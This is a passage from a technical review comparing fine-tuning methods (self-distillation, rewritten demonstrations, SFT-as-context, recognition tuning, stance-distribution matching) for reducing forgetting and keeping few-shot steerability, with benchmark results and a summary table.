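On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems on its own and all of them when it acted as the teacher, with the matching demonstration provided. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than the SFT model did, with a KL of 0.68 compared with 1.26. If KL predicts forgetting, distilling from this teacher should reduce it. After self-distillation, the student learned new skills better than with SFT, and its average score on six older benchmarks was almost unchanged. Training offline on the teacher's responses worked less well than self-distillation, so training on the student's own samples contributed to the result.

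Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from examples. On science questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. The student model sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had been given no text.

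Shenfeld and colleagues did not test few-shot behaviour after training, but their results give some indirect evidence that it survived. One model learned three skills in sequence, and learning the second and third depended on a teacher that could still use demonstrations. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) is more cautious about training on a series of tasks, and calls self-distillation a "powerful yet fragile training signal".

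### Rewriting the demonstrations first

A developer can also keep ordinary SFT and change the demonstrations. The ideal dataset would contain the model's own responses with the wrong ones filtered out, but a model that almost never solves a problem can't produce it. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, start from an expert's solution and move it gradually towards text the model would write:

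1. Cut the current solution at a random point and keep the first part.
2. Have the model write a new ending, with the expert's solution in its prompt.
3. Compute how probable the old and new versions are for the model without the expert's solution.
4. Accept the new version with a probability that depends on this comparison, and repeat.

If the two versions are equally easy to propose from each other, the method always accepts a new version that is more probable, and accepts one that is half as probable half the time. In general, it multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by a correction for how easily the model proposes each version. The method builds the solution in blocks, with ten of these steps for each block.

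After SFT on the rewritten solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 66.0% on chemistry questions, compared with 61.8% after either ordinary SFT or self-distillation. Its average on five older benchmarks fell from about 60 before training to 58.6, compared with 56.8 after self-distillation and 52.0 after ordinary SFT.

The other results are less clear. On medical questions, asking the model once to rewrite each solution in its own words preserved older abilities almost as well as the full method (51.2 versus 51.6). The model scored 52.3% on MMLU after the full method, compared with 61.4% after ordinary SFT. In mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4 over four tests after SFT on rewritten solutions and 45.7 after GRPO. Most of that lead comes from one test, MATH500. Without it, the averages are 51.8 and 50.5.

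The developer has to rewrite the solutions only once, but rewriting one of the maximum length requires generating well over 100,000 tokens. The data also suit only one model. Qwen did much worse when trained on solutions rewritten for Olmo than when trained with any of the other methods. Karan and colleagues did not measure few-shot steerability.

### Keeping the original model

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, avoid the problem by using two models. The fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then writes the final response, given the question, that answer and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.

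One study tested 19 pairs of models on 11 benchmarks, comparing each original model and its fine-tuned version with a combination of the two. For the mathematics models, the average score on AIME 2024 was 11.3% for the originals, 56.0% for the fine-tuned versions and 53.8% for the combination. On IFEval, the originals scored 71.3%, the fine-tuned versions 52.7% and the combination 69.8%. The combination can also use both sets of abilities in one response. When users described food in other languages, models fine-tuned to estimate nutrition from English descriptions replied in the user's language 1.9% of the time, while the combination did so 73.7% of the time.

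The method requires no training, so the original model's weights, and whatever few-shot ability they support, stay unchanged. However, every request needs two models and two responses. The original models were often tuned assistants, which may already have lost some steerability. A confident first answer could also pull the second model away from the examples in the prompt. Tang and colleagues did not test prompts with contrary examples.

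### Training for other perspectives

Dierking and colleagues found two remedies in experiments that trained models towards one side of a cultural question. The first, recognition tuning, adds a short round of SFT on questions like those in their recognition test, covering both sides. A small number of updates raised the Llama-3.1 models' steerability on new questions from near zero, where the original SFT had left it, to over 90%, and the models largely kept their trained default.

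That is a large effect for little training, but the steering prompts and the recognition questions had similar wording. Dierking and colleagues caution that some of the improvement may be transfer between closely related tasks. The developer also has to know in advance which perspectives users will ask for.

The second remedy, stance-distribution matching, changes the RLHF objective itself. The developer chooses a target q for how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises

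E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π₀) − λ KL(p‖q)

where p is the share of the policy's responses that express each perspective, and λ is the weight on matching the target. For a single prompt, the best share for each perspective is proportional to

(its share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−a) × (its target share)^a, with a = λ/(λ + β)

Suppose a model trained with ordinary RLHF would take one side 98% of the time and the target is 50%. At the optimum, the model takes that side 87.5% of the time with λ = β and about 73% with λ = 3β. Responses on the same side keep the same relative probabilities as under ordinary RLHF, so the better-written ones are still more likely.

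Few-shot steering could be easier when a model favours one side with 87.5% probability rather than 98%. The odds against the other side are then 7 to 1 instead of 49 to 1. If each example triples the odds in favour of the other side, an ideal Bayesian reader needs two examples to switch instead of four.

The practical version gives a weaker guarantee. One language-model judge picks the prompts that involve the chosen dimension, and another rates the stance of several responses to each prompt. Training then pools the ratings from all these prompts and compares them with the target. A model could therefore match the target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, and still have a strong default on every question.

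In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method increased a reward for one cultural dimension while moving the mix of views on another closer to its target. Dierking and colleagues leave the method's effect on steerability to future work.

### How far the tests reach

Stance-distribution matching is the only remedy in the table below that researchers tested during training on a preference reward. Several others started from released assistants. Those results show that the remedies can work after earlier post-training, but not that they protect few-shot behaviour during preference training.

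| Remedy | What researchers measured | Models | Tested during preference training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol tuning | Few-shot accuracy, including flipped labels | Flan-PaLM, 8 to 540 billion parameters | No |
| Spectrum Tuning | Prediction of people's answers from examples, variety, calibration | Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B | No, but one test started from released assistants |
| Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the trained task | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion | No |
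| Value matrix only | Accuracy with no examples and with seven | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | No, started from a released assistant |
| On-policy distillation | Instruction following, knowledge of documents | Qwen3-8B | No, started from a released assistant |
| Self-distillation | New skills, older benchmarks | Qwen2.5, 3 to 14 billion; Olmo 3 7B Think | No, started from released assistants |
| Rewritten demonstrations | New skills, older benchmarks | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Olmo 3 7B | No |
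| SFT-as-context | Fine-tuned skills, general abilities | 19 pairs of models | No |
| Recognition tuning | Steering by instruction | Llama-3.1 | No, only after SFT |
| Stance-distribution matching | Default mix of perspectives | Llama 3 8B, after SFT | Yes |
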